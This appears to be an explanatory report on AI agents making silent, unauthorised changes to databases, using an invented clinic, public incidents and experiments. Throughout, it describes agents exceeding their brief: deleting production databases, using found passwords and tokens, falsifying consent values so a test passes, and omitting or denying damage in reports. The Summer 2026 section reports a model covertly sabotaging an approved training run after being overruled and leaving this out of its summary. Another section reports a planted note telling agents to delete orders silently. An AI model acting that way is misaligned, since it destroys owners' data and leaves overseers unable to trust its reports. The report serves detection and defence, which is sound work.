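# AI agents that change protected data without notice, and how to detect it

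## What counts as a silent, unauthorised change

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as running a program, sending a message or changing a record. Organisations now let agents write to their databases to correct entries, load new data or alter the structure when an application needs it. With the same access, an agent can make changes that nobody asked for, such as overwriting legally protected records, altering the rules for what data the database accepts, or copying personal details to a place with weaker protection. If nobody tells the people responsible for the data, such a change remains until someone happens to notice it.

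### How an agent reaches a database

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its inputs, and a separate program carries out the operation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that damaged files, calls this program the harness. The harness returns each result to the model, which then writes its next call, and this loop can run for hundreds of rounds in one task. The Model Context Protocol (2024), a standard for connecting models to outside systems, lists database queries among the uses of tools and lets the model choose which tool to use and when. It recommends keeping a human in the loop but does not require it.

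To use a database, the harness logs in under an account, and the database checks every command against that account's permissions. The database doesn't check whether a command fits the task, because the harness doesn't send it the user's request.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, built about the simplest database agent that works. It had three tools, which ran a database statement, listed the tables and submitted a final report. It worked over a single open connection for at most 15 turns. Half of the set-up used the account that the vendor's quickstart instructions provide, usually a superuser, which may do anything. The other half used a narrow account that could edit records but, on most of the databases, could not remove whole tables. Six small models, running on one laptop, completed 9,468 trials on a made-up shop. The study tested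 no commercial agents, so its counts are good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but not of how often it occurs elsewhere.

### Tables, transactions and triggers

PostgreSQL is a widely used open-source database, and its *Concepts* describes a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data. In a clinic's patients table, each row represents a patient and one column holds phone numbers. The schema is the structure around the rows: the tables and columns, their types, the constraints (rules such as "this field may not be empty"), the triggers, the views (stored queries that behave like tables) and the access rules. The state is the schema and the rows at one moment. A migration changes the schema, or moves or converts the rows, and developers usually write it as a script.

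Databases group changes into transactions, so that either all of them take effect or none does. PostgreSQL's *Transactions* uses the example of a bank transfer, where a crash must not leave one account debited and the other uncredited. The command BEGIN opens a transaction, COMMIT makes its changes permanent and visible to everyone else, and ROLLBACK cancels them. Without a BEGIN, each statement commits as soon as it succeeds, so if an agent sends its statements one at a time this way, nobody can check the result and reject it before it becomes permanent. ROLLBACK also works differently across databases. Kaya and colleagues confirmed that PostgreSQL and SQLite can restore a table dropped inside an open transaction, while MySQL and MariaDB commit automatically before a structural change, so ROLLBACK cannot restore the table.

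A trigger is code stored in the database that runs automatically when a given kind of change occurs. According to PostgreSQL's *Overview of Trigger Behavior*, it runs in the same transaction as the statement that set it off, and it can set off other triggers, with no fixed limit on the length of the chain. It normally runs with the permissions of the account that caused it, but its author can mark it to run with its owner's permissions instead. A single statement can then change tables that the agent's account can't write to. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. When it does, a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved, and the database returns an ordinary success message.

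### The clinic

An invented clinic will serve as the running example. It has 10,000 patients, each with one consent record. In 400 of those records the research-consent field is empty, because nobody ever asked the patient. A developer tells an agent to add a preferred-language column to the patients table, so that appointment reminders can go out in the right language. The agent adds the column and runs the application's tests, and one test fails on the empty consent values. The agent then does three more things. In PostgreSQL's dialect the whole job might look like this (NULL is the database's mark for an empty field):

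```sql
ALTER TABLE patients ADD COLUMN preferred_language text;

UPDATE consents SET research_consent = 'agreed'
  WHERE research_consent IS NULL;

ALTER TABLE consents
  ALTER COLUMN research_consent SET NOT NULL;

CREATE TABLE reminders AS SELECT name, phone FROM patients;
GRANT ALL ON reminders TO PUBLIC;
```

The second statement sets all 400 empty values to "agreed", and the third makes the field mandatory. The last two copy every name and phone number into a new reminder table and give every account on the server access to it. The reminders work, and the agent reports success.

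The developer approved only the column. The agent's report could still be entirely true, since the reminders do work. But 400 records now show an agreement that no patient gave, and they look exactly like the records of patients who did agree. Making the field mandatory makes this harder to undo. PostgreSQL would have rejected that rule while the 400 gaps were there, and now nobody can restore the gaps without first removing the rule.

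### What makes a change unauthorised, and what makes it silent

The brief is what someone asked the agent to do and the limits that came with the request. An unauthorised change is a lasting change that neither the brief nor a valid approval covers, even if the agent's permissions allowed it.

The word "lasting" keeps the definition narrow. *TraceGrant* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents that work across networks, uses the broader term "task effect" for any "observable, persistent, or operationally consequential change outside the agent". A change that the agent makes and rolls back before the commit may count as a task effect, but it leaves nothing in the database to find or repair.

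Zhang and colleagues make "covers" exact by writing the approved outcome as a collection A of changes and the actual outcome as a collection E. For the invoice, A holds one item, the status going from pending to paid, while E holds that item plus the inserted notification. Any change in E that is missing from A is unauthorised. Depending on what the comparison records, repeated items count separately, so a payment entered twice does not match a payment entered once. An owner might object that she installed the notification trigger herself and doesn't mind it. That is a fair reason to add the notification to A, where the next reader can see it, because until she does, nobody can tell whether she wants this side effect or has forgotten about it.

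Loose wording causes more trouble than triggers do. In one task, Kaya and colleagues told an agent to tidy up the production data by removing anything not on a list of tables the application used. The list left out a backup copy of the orders, and protected rows were lost in more than four in five trials on PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite. With ordinary data, the agent would only have been following a bad instruction. But law, contract or the owner's rules forbid changing or copying protected data without *specific* authority. Some rows in the backup were marked as under legal hold, and a general instruction to remove unlisted data is hardly specific authority to delete them.

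An approval must also still be valid when the write takes place. If the clinic's vendor, or the invoice's, is added to a blocklist after someone approves the payment, the approval no longer authorises it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes tests in which the owner withdrew or altered an approval in the middle of a task. The agents' own tools could have revealed 14 of these changes. Four of the five models still completed between 8 and 13 of the 14 writes, and the fifth completed 6 of the 11 it answered. Timing explains some of these failures. One model, Qwen, made 15 unauthorised writes in all, and for 12 of them it sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could reach it.

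An unauthorised change is silent if nobody tells a person responsible for the data when it happens. Recording the change in a log that no one reads does not count as telling them. In the clinic, a message to the developer might not count either, if someone else is responsible for the consent records.

### Permission, brief and notice

Each change raises three independent questions: whether the account had permission, whether the brief covered the change and whether anyone was told about it. The clinic's new column passes on all three if the agent mentions it. If the agent forgets to, the clinic has a gap in its documentation but no unauthorised change.

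It is dangerous for an agent to have permission to make changes that its task doesn't call for, and this is easy to set up by accident. In PostgreSQL, an account that may add a column to a table may also make the table's other columns mandatory. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) shows the difference between permission and task in a test with files. The agent was told to read and summarise an inventory file, and a planted instruction told it to read the payroll file too. The model, Gemma 3 4B, requested the payroll file. The request succeeded with a broad credential and failed with every credential limited to the task. Kaya and colleagues saw a similar problem in a database without any planted instruction. Five orders with negative totals made a nightly revenue report fail, and the prompt told the agent to make the report work again. In 19 of 612 trials, the agent deleted production orders,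 which is close to what the clinic's agent does with its failing test.

An agent can also make an authorised change through an unauthorised login. In another task in the same study, the user asked for a new required field in the orders table, but the narrow account was not allowed to make structural changes. In 18 trials the agent was refused, looked through the tables, found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted there, and used it to add the field. Because the user had requested the field, the change counts as authorised under the definition above, and checks on the data alone would pass it. In one further trial, on MariaDB, an agent used a found password to remove a table it had been told to remove, and said so in its report.

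The remaining case is an unauthorised change that the agent discloses. Suppose the clinic's agent had finished by reporting, "I set 400 empty consent values to 'agreed' so that the test would pass". The change would be just as wrong, but the clinic could reverse it the same afternoon.

### Silence without intent

An agent can fail to report a change without intending to hide it. Kaya and colleagues counted 739 trials that ended in damage. In 123 of them the agent left no report, and in 122 of those it had used up its 15 turns. In at least 26 of the 616 reports that agents did write, the agent missed or denied the change. The number may be higher, because the researchers reread only the reports that their scoring program had flagged.

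Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases, and it recognised the harm and apologised in 21%. The researchers classed the remaining 11% as lying, which includes inventing test results. Where the user's awareness was known, 83% noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. These awareness figures surely understate how often misuse goes unnoticed, because people can only report what they have noticed. The cases in which the victim stayed unaware came from security researchers.

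An agent can also be mistaken about what it has changed. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a test in a simulated shop where a customer lookup matched two people but returned only one, and agents wrote to the wrong customer's account. An agent that makes this error can describe its work in good faith and still leave everyone uninformed, because it has mistaken the wrong record for the right one.

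Sometimes the intention to conceal a change comes from a third party. Kaya and colleagues planted a support note telling "automated assistants" to delete every cancelled order and not to mention it. On the four databases that use standard SQL commands, agents that read the note deleted the orders in 35% to 48% of trials.

The people who look after the data need a definition that doesn't depend on the agent's motives. The 400 consents are equally false whether the agent hid them, forgot to report them or ran out of turns before it could. Motive matters when deciding whether to keep using the model.

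### Structure, values and location

A schema change alters what data the database will accept from then on, or who may see it. When the clinic's agent makes the research consent field mandatory, existing patients' records stay the same. But the receptionist cannot register the next patient, number 10,001, without entering an answer to the consent question, which nobody has asked the patient yet.

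A change to the values alters what is recorded but leaves the structure as it was. The 400 consents are an example, as are added or deleted rows. Some changes affect both values and structure. Dropping a table, for instance, removes part of the schema and all of the table's records in one statement.

The third kind is a change in where the data is held. When the agent fills the reminder table, it creates a second copy of patients' names and phone numbers, with its own access rules. The originals in the patients table are unchanged. If a patient later has the clinic delete her number, the number will remain in the copy.

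Defaults that the agent may never check determine how exposed such a copy is. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, used to make every new table in the default area reachable through its web interface, but now requires an explicit grant. Supabase explains that the old default dated from a time when a human reviewed each schema change, whereas agents and scripts now create tables too, often without review. If a public table lacks row-level security (the rules that decide which rows each user may see), anyone who has the project's web address can read, change and delete its contents, according to Supabase's *RLS Disabled in Public*.

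The reminder table is inside the clinic's database, so creating it also changes the schema. But a copy that goes into a file, a message or another company's system can leave the database unchanged. When the agent in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* read the payroll file, the researchers' fingerprint of the system's state did not change.

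## What agents have done to databases

The clinic is invented, and the publicly reported cases are rather different. In each of the four below, an agent, or a tool it was running, emptied or deleted a whole production database (the live one that an organisation and its customers rely on), and the owners found out quickly. The evidence on less noticeable changes comes from a study of damaged files and from experiments.

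### Four lost databases

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for people who build software companies. In July 2025 he was making an app for it with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. By the ninth day he had declared a freeze, during which the agent was to change nothing, but it deleted the production database anyway. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to a post quoted in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), Lemkin found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why. The agent then said it had run commands without permission and, as Fortune (2025) reported, gave panic over empty query results as the reason.

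The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. He believed it at first, but a day after announcing the loss he wrote that the rollback had worked. According to Fortune, he thought the agent had either made up the claim or had no information that a rollback was available. He later told the magazine that he should have challenged what the agent told him about the deletion.

Lemkin also accused the agent of inventing data. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his complaint that it covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and describes a video in which he spoke of a 4,000-record database full of fictional people. He is the only first-hand source for this. He complained about fake data before he discovered the deletion, and The Register lists the fictional people among the agent's other errors, so there is no good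 reason to think that the agent made them up to hide the deletion. If Lemkin is right about them, they are closer to this report's subject than the deletion is, because a batch job that would fail if the database were missing may still run on a table of plausible people.

The loss at DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses, began when its founder, Alexey Grigorev, moved to a new laptop, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* on his newsletter alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to Amazon's cloud. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps an inventory file of everything it manages. That file was still on Grigorev's old computer, so Terraform found nothing listed and began to build everything again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete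 the duplicates and leave the existing systems alone.

Grigorev also copied the old inventory across so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent replaced the current inventory with the old one, and he didn't notice. It then said it would use Terraform to destroy what Terraform had created, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates one at a time. That seemed logical to him, and he let it go ahead. But the inventory now listed the course platform, so the command removed the platform's database and its automatic backups.

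Grigorev found out when he opened the course platform and it was down. He asked the agent where the database was, and it told him the database was gone. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see, and about a day later he had everything back, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. Grigorev blames himself and says the agent had advised him to keep the two projects separate. The agent did announce the deletion, but Grigorev missed the swapped file, which changed what the deletion would remove. He had consented only to deleting the duplicates.

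PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how an agent deleted its production database on 24 April 2026. The agent, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor, was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the database, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file, where the token had been kept for managing web domains. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which were stored on the same volume.

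When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked, and it listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession, but it is better read as a plausible account that the model composed afterwards because he asked for one, and it can't establish why the agent acted. Crane does not say what alerted him to the deletion, but within ten minutes he had written publicly to Railway's chief executive. The next morning, rental firms had no record of who the customers at their counters were.

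Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request carried a valid token, so Railway's servers treated it like a request from any deployment script. Railway later recovered the whole database. Crane writes that every Railway token gave complete access, but Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens existed and that the set-up process failed to make the right choice obvious. In both accounts, the token let the agent do something that its task did not require.

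The case with the least public information is a production database at Supabase that lost its contents in late July 2026. According to Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, every table was empty ten minutes into a developer's session with an agent. Madden works for Prisma, which makes a widely known migration tool. To plan a migration, older versions of the tool replay all earlier migrations in a scratch database, called the shadow database, which they wipe at the start of each run without a confirmation prompt. Many hosting companies don't let the tool create this database itself, so the developer has to enter its address by hand. If somebody enters the production database's address instead, planning a migration erases the production data.

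Madden mentions the Supabase loss right after explaining this setting, and adds that developers using hosts like Supabase fill it in by hand. He implies, but doesn't quite say, that the setting caused the loss. He doesn't describe the agent's task or what it told the developer. He also has a reason to favour this explanation, because he is introducing a new version of the tool that has no shadow database. If he is right, the agent may have requested only a plan, and the person approving the command would have seen nothing about deleting data.

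He describes another loss that began much like the clinic's. Someone asked an agent to add one field, and the agent ended up dropping 87 tables. The migration tool warned about data loss, but its error message also included the option that turns the warning off. The agent's settings pointed to the production database, and the tool did not check for this.

### Why silent changes are missing from public reports

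These owners noticed because something stopped working or whole tables were empty. The fixes that followed address the same kind of damage. Replit separated its development databases from production ones, and Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its API. Grigorev now restores a copy of his database every night and counts the rows in one table. The clinic's database would pass that test even with 400 false consents in it, because the agent changed values without changing the number of rows.

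Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from the public issue pages of software projects (205 reports), and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. In total, 158 reports described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness with no demonstrated effect. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers refined the definitions while reviewing its labels.

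The figures on reactions and awareness, such as the 68% of agents that carried on as if nothing had happened and the 8% of users who never noticed, are based on the 207 reports of harm or attack, excluding those where the answer was unknown. Overwriting made up 44% of cases in this sample, deletion 39%, and leaked secrets the rest. Some agents had replaced real content with generated data. So agents make less obvious changes than the four database incidents suggest, at least to files. Such changes come to light more often in files, probably in part because programmers keep old versions of their code and compare them, while few people reread the rows of a database. Zhong and colleagues observe that even in code, a deletion can go unnoticed when it makes the errors go away, just as the clinic's false consents stopped the test from failing.

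A change becomes a public report only if somebody notices it, traces it to an agent and is willing to publish it. It takes almost no effort to notice a deleted database and trace the deletion to an agent. Whoever eventually finds an altered consent record may well suspect a clerk or an old import, and a clinic that has falsified patients' consent has good reasons not to publish it.

A made-up example shows how strong the first filter can be. Suppose agents delete data and silently alter it equally often, and people notice 95% of the deletions but only 5% of the alterations. If everyone who notices publishes, the public record will contain 19 deletions for every alteration. The same record would appear if people noticed everything and deletions were 19 times as common. So the scarcity of reported silent changes is poor evidence that they are rare, and no evidence that they are common. Finding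 out how often they happen requires inspecting data whether or not anything seems wrong.

### What a comparison of the data found

Kaya and colleagues made that inspection in all 9,468 of their trials. Their scoring program compared the database before and after each task and did not use the agent's own account to detect damage. They ran the made-up shop on nine systems, including PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and Apache Kafka, which stores streams of messages and has no query language.

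The study centered on twelve tasks, each worded three ways. Four were controls, such as marking an order as shipped. The other eight each contained a hazard that the prompt did not point out. An agent might have to free up space on a nearly full disk, or clean up a staging area that was easy to confuse with production. Four models attempted each version three times with each type of account the system offered, and two more models attempted a smaller set.

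Every fiftieth record carried a legal-hold mark. The main measure was the share of trials in which an agent deleted or altered a marked record when the task did not call for it and the database's own undo features could not restore it. With the default account, that share ranged from zero in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The agents were no more careful on Cassandra, where they destroyed marked records in 62 of the 432 trials, but those records could be restored from the snapshots that Cassandra takes by default.

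In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the only marked records lost were in the backup copy of the orders, and the originals survived. The highest rate of permanent loss for original records was 11%, on Valkey, and no other system exceeded about 7%. When the researchers reran a task with a different random seed, they got the same outcome 94% to 96% of the time, so the 432 trials on each system amount to about a dozen independent tests. The rates depend heavily on which tasks the researchers chose, and they also depend on the model. With the default account, the loss rate ranged from 3.0% for one model to 16.8% for another.

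The comparison also let the researchers check the agents' reports. In 172 of the 739 damaging trials, the scoring program found no report, a report that denied any change, or one that named none of the changed objects. The researchers read the 49 written reports among these and judged 23 to be accurate. The program had wrongly flagged some of the 23 because they named the dropped table and then said a different table was untouched. The remaining 149 trials, or 20% of the damaging ones, had no usable account of the damage. In 123 of them the agent wrote no report, and in the other 26 the report missed or denied the change (4% of the reports written).

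Both percentages are minimums, because the program accepted any report that named a changed object and did not claim that nothing had changed. Under that rule, the clinic's agent could pass by writing "fixed the failing test on the consents table". Even so, the agents did better than expected. Before the trials began, the researchers registered a prediction that more than a quarter of damaging trials would end in a missing or misleading report, and the results did not meet the threshold they had set for it.

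Most of the 149 sessions are easy to deal with because they had no report. An operator can notice this and treat every unfinished session as suspect. The other 26 sessions ended normally, with a report that gave a reader no reason to look further.

### Larger models

None of the six models in this experiment was a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The largest had 35 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and used about 3 billion of them at a time. Within the small range of sizes that Kaya and colleagues tested, larger models did not consistently do less damage. Permanent loss was 12.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% for one with 9 billion and 12.7% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single seed, which is enough to rule out a dramatic improvement with size but not a modest one.

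SABER (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, covers a much wider range and scores each agent by the state in which it leaves a project's workspace. According to Kaya and colleagues' summary of the results, every model had a harmful-action rate above 54%, and the rate changed little between models of 9 billion and 397 billion parameters. This suggests that size alone will not solve the problem. But a harmful action in a project workspace is not necessarily a silent change to a database, and a benchmark built around risky situations will produce a higher rate than ordinary work would.

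DBA-Bench (2026) tests frontier models and specialised database agents on 106 faults in PostgreSQL, and deducts points for unsafe behaviour. It has only one run per fault, and it doesn't compare the agent's report with the damage the agent did. Kaya and colleagues searched the literature broadly and found no other benchmark that makes this comparison. In the PocketOS deletion, a flagship model destroyed a production database during a routine task. It is still unknown how often frontier models change records and leave the change out of their reports.

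### Carelessness and concealment

Most of this evidence fits carelessness. In the file study, Zhong and colleagues traced 76 reports to an agent that pursued the wrong goal, such as rewriting a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In 50 reports, the agent did more than the user had asked for. In 28, the harness had condensed a long session to save space and dropped the user's instruction from the model's context. An order to change nothing until Monday can be lost this way, and the agent will then break the freeze without any sign that it is disobeying.

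To conceal a change, an agent must have the information that it made the change and withhold it so that people won't find out. A false statement alone doesn't prove this. The 11% of file cases that the researchers classed as lying include agents that claimed to have fixed bugs they had not fixed, and agents that made up recovery steps. Both would look the same if they were confident mistakes. The Replit agent's statement about the rollback is just as ambiguous. To tell concealment from error, an investigator needs a record of the agent's reasoning before it acted, which is rarely available for the public incidents.

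Lynch, Hughes and colleagues had such records for *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026), published by Anthropic, because they staged the events themselves. The model played a research agent at an AI company. Its project lead had overruled its objection to a training experiment, and the run was due to start that night. In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the run would alert the team, and that it should intervene subtly. It tampered with the run so that the job would finish normally without doing what the team had approved, and left this out of its summary. When the project lead asked whether the summary omitted any local changes, the model admitted what it had done.

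The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of twelve models, and another model sorted the transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro made covert changes in 11 of its 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so once, when it made an unauthorised backup copy and didn't mention it. The other ten models made no covert changes in 200 runs. Many of them interfered without permission but told the team, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of its 20 runs.

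These rates can't be carried over to ordinary database work. Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures, and they repeatedly adjusted the scenario while testing it on a few models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too few runs to show whether the suspicion made a difference. The scenario also gave the model a motive, because it had argued against a decision, and a developer's request for a new column provides no such motive. The zeros should be read with similar caution, since a model that hides something in 15% of such runs would still have about a 4% chance of hiding nothing in 20. The experiment does show that at least one widely available model can make a change, work out that people would object and write a report that leaves it out.

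Sometimes the person giving the instructions wants the agent to hide something. In another of these simulations, a founder who was closing his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tidy a file of the company's assets. One line recorded a $35,000 payment to him. He called it outdated and confusing, and the model replaced it with a general reserve for closing costs. It later refused to rewrite the board's minutes to make the payment look approved. The model told the founder exactly what it had changed in the file, but nobody told his investors, and he had no right to hide the payment from them.

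## Why ordinary monitoring misses these changes

On the day the clinic's agent filled in 400 consents, the clinic's monitoring would have shown nothing unusual. Monitoring software usually checks whether the database is reachable, whether the application returns errors, how fast it responds and how full the disk is. Tests check whether features work, and some owners also count rows. These checks detect when a system has stopped working, but the clinic's system seemed to work better than before because a test that used to fail now passed.

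### What a success message covers

A database reports success when a statement breaks none of the rules in its schema, but many rules that matter to the owner are not in the schema. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra a schema for students and instructors and asked the models to write statements covered by six such rules, including a limit of five advisees per instructor. When the prompt left the rules out, none of the 60 statements contained a check, so the database would have accepted a sixth advisee.

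When the prompt listed the rules, 40 of 60 statements made the write conditional. Such a statement changes no rows and raises no error if its condition fails, so the program that sent it can treat a refused write as finished. The researchers read the statements but did not run them.

Tests have a similar gap because they usually check only for the requested result. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an evaluation of agents on business software, scored its tasks this way, so an agent that created the right record and a second, unwanted one still passed. The researchers therefore reviewed every write request in 5,825 runs and found that unrequested writes were rare. This finding helps balance the results of experiments built around hazards. But each task took place in one session on one platform, and the researchers examined the agents' requests and the platform's replies,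 not the data itself, so they could have missed changes the platform made on its own.

The examples below use the clinic's database and PostgreSQL's dialect, except where the text names another product.

### Empty values filled with a default

```sql
UPDATE patients SET allergies = 'none'
  WHERE allergies IS NULL;
```

A doctor who sees an empty allergy field will ask the patient, but after this update the doctor reads that the patient has no allergies. The update doesn't change the row count, and every value is valid. A data-quality dashboard that counts missing fields will even show an improvement.

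The change is visible in the number of empty fields, which falls to zero in one step while the number of patients with "none" rises by the same amount. As with the consents, the clinic needs an earlier copy of the records to repair them.

### Column types narrowed

```sql
ALTER TABLE patients ALTER COLUMN phone
  TYPE varchar(10) USING phone::varchar(10);
ALTER TABLE prescriptions ALTER COLUMN dose_mg TYPE numeric(4,1);
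```

PostgreSQL normally returns an error instead of storing text that is too long for its column. But according to PostgreSQL's *Character Types*, an explicit cast (an instruction to convert a value to a given type) cuts the text to fit without an error. The first statement contains such a cast, which shortens 555-010-4477 to 555-010-44. An agent that gets this error can avoid it by adding a cast.

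PostgreSQL rounds decimals to the number of places the column allows, even without a cast. The second statement turns a dose of 0.125 mg into 0.1 mg, which is 20% less. The application still displays a phone number and a dose, and a test with short phone numbers and round doses will pass.

Software that blocks dangerous commands may not help either. Kaya and colleagues tested a denylist, a filter that rejects statements matching destructive patterns, on a set of known mistakes. The filter could not identify a narrowing type change as destructive. A schema test would show the new type immediately, but the clinic would have to compare the old and new values to find out which patients the change affected.

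### Rows marked as deleted

```sql
UPDATE patients SET archived = true
  WHERE last_visit < '2022-01-01';
```

When a user deletes something, many applications keep the row but flag it as deleted and hide it, which developers call a soft delete. If an agent sets that flag on many patients' rows, a receptionist who searches for one of those patients finds nobody and may register the patient a second time. The row count stays the same, but the number of active patients drops sharply.

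Part of Kaya and colleagues' scoring counted an agent as obeying the planted note about cancelled orders only if orders disappeared. It therefore missed eight trials on OpenSearch, a search engine that stores documents, in which agents carried out the instruction as a soft delete. The comparison of marked records worked better here because it used a fingerprint of each record's contents.

That comparison also missed some deletions. In the 19 trials where agents deleted orders to repair the revenue report, they removed only unmarked rows, and the study's main measures did not detect the loss. The researchers found it by reading transcripts, but a row count would also have caught it.

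### Side effects of triggers and cascades

```sql
-- consents.recorded_by refers to staff(id) ON DELETE SET NULL
DELETE FROM staff WHERE id = 7;
```

A foreign key links rows in one table to rows in another, and it can specify what the database does when the referenced row is deleted. Here, deleting a former nurse's entry blanks the recorded_by field in every consent she took. The delete statement doesn't mention the consents table, whose row count stays the same.

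These cascades may also be missing from MySQL's logs. Oracle's *No More Hidden Changes* explains that before version 9.6, MySQL's storage component carried them out internally. With row-based logging, they did not appear in the binary log, the running record of changes that copies of the database and many auditing tools rely on.

An audit trigger to record every change to the consents table would have had the same problem, because a cascade would not have set it off. According to Oracle's *No More Silent Foreign Key Cascades*, version 9.7 can run such triggers, but only after someone turns on the enable_cascade_triggers setting. With the default settings, the clinic's audit table would still be empty after the nurse's entry was gone.

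Checking a statement before it runs can miss changes made by database triggers. Zhang and colleagues used AgentSpec, a tool that applies rules to agents' actions, with a rule limiting which tables a statement could write to. The rule rejected all nine statements that openly contained an unapproved write. The researchers then left the statements unchanged and added triggers that wrote an extra row, left a row out or altered a value. The rule let all 27 faulty results through.

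Rolling back whenever a tool reports an error didn't work either. In a separate test on 12 business tasks, it accepted all 36 results with an altered value because none had caused an error. Reading back the requested record can also mislead. In the invoice example, it would confirm the new status but miss the notification. A comparison has to include the tables the statement doesn't name.

### Masking and access rules loosened

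```sql
ALTER TABLE patients MODIFY COLUMN phone UNSET MASKING POLICY;
```

In Snowflake, a hosted data warehouse, a masking policy hides values when someone queries them, for example by showing asterisks to everyone outside the payroll department. Removing the policy doesn't change the stored values, so comparing the stored records before and after shows no difference. Existing queries still run, but some of them now return real phone numbers. People who can suddenly see more data have little reason to report a fault.

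By default, the owner of a table cannot remove its masking policy, according to Snowflake's *Understanding Column-level Security*. That protects the clinic unless the agent has a more powerful role. An agent with enough authority could also rewrite the policy and leave it attached to the column. One policy can cover thousands of columns, and they would all look as protected as before.

A schema test therefore needs to store the text of each policy as well as its name. The clinic could also run a daily query on the phone column from a restricted account and raise an alarm if a real number comes back.

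### Retention periods shortened

```sql
UPDATE settings SET value = '30 days'
  WHERE name = 'access_log_retention';
```

Suppose a clinic keeps a log of who opened which patient's record, and a nightly job deletes entries older than a year. An agent shortens that limit to a month by changing one row in the database. The change itself deletes nothing, but that night the job removes about eleven months of the log. The deletion looks routine because the job deletes old entries every night, and the agent may have finished its work hours earlier.

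Kaya and colleagues recorded a clear case in the task with the nearly full disk, where an agent on Kafka cut the retention period of the production audit log from seven days to four. Kafka discards older data at its next check, by default within five minutes. On ClickHouse, an analytics database, an agent changed a similar setting, which immediately deleted older orders.

The clinic can catch the cause by treating the settings row as protected data, and the effect by watching the date of the oldest log entry, which should move forward one day at a time.

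### Tables renamed or replaced

```sql
ALTER TABLE consents RENAME TO consents_old;
CREATE TABLE consents (LIKE consents_old INCLUDING ALL);
INSERT INTO consents SELECT * FROM consents_old;
```

Renaming a table without replacing it usually causes noticeable errors. In one of Kaya and colleagues' trials, an agent renamed the orders table to orders_old and never restored the name, which would break any application that reads orders. Replacing the table is harder to notice, because the clinic's application still finds a table called consents with the expected columns and rows.

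But the new table lacks some of the old one's protection. In *Re: CREATE TABLE LIKE INCLUDING POLICIES*, a message to other PostgreSQL developers, Lane (2026) points out that `CREATE TABLE LIKE` can't copy the original table's owner or permissions. He was answering a proposal to make it copy row-level security policies, which he doubted was a good idea.

Triggers also stay with the old table. If one of them recorded every change to the consents, it will not record changes made in the new table. Views still read from the old table too, so a report built on one will show the consents as they were on the day of the replacement. A schema test can find all of these problems if it covers triggers, views and permissions as well as columns.

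### Data copied to a less protected place

```sql
INSERT INTO call_list SELECT name, phone FROM patients;
```

The clinic's agent created a new table for its reminders. If it had used an existing table, as in this example, the schema would not have changed. In either case, comparing the patients table with its earlier version shows no difference.

Copying data from a masked column can expose the real values or lose them. Snowflake warns that a role with access to unmasked values can insert them into a column without a masking policy, where anyone with sufficient access to that table can read them. If a role can read only asterisks, a table copied under that role stores asterisks. An agent working under such a role could rebuild the patient table from a query and lose every real phone number without changing the row count.

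If an AI agent copies patients' names and phone numbers from a clinic's database to a file, the database may record only an ordinary read. To find the copy, the clinic needs to track where its data came from, or to include a fictional patient whose phone number should never appear outside the patients table.

### How people miss them

The person who approves an agent's work often reads its summary, which is much shorter than the data. In the trials described earlier, some summaries left out or denied damage. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to compare database states instead of relying on the summary. An accurate summary can be just as unhelpful, because most readers would read "fixed the failing test" as good news.

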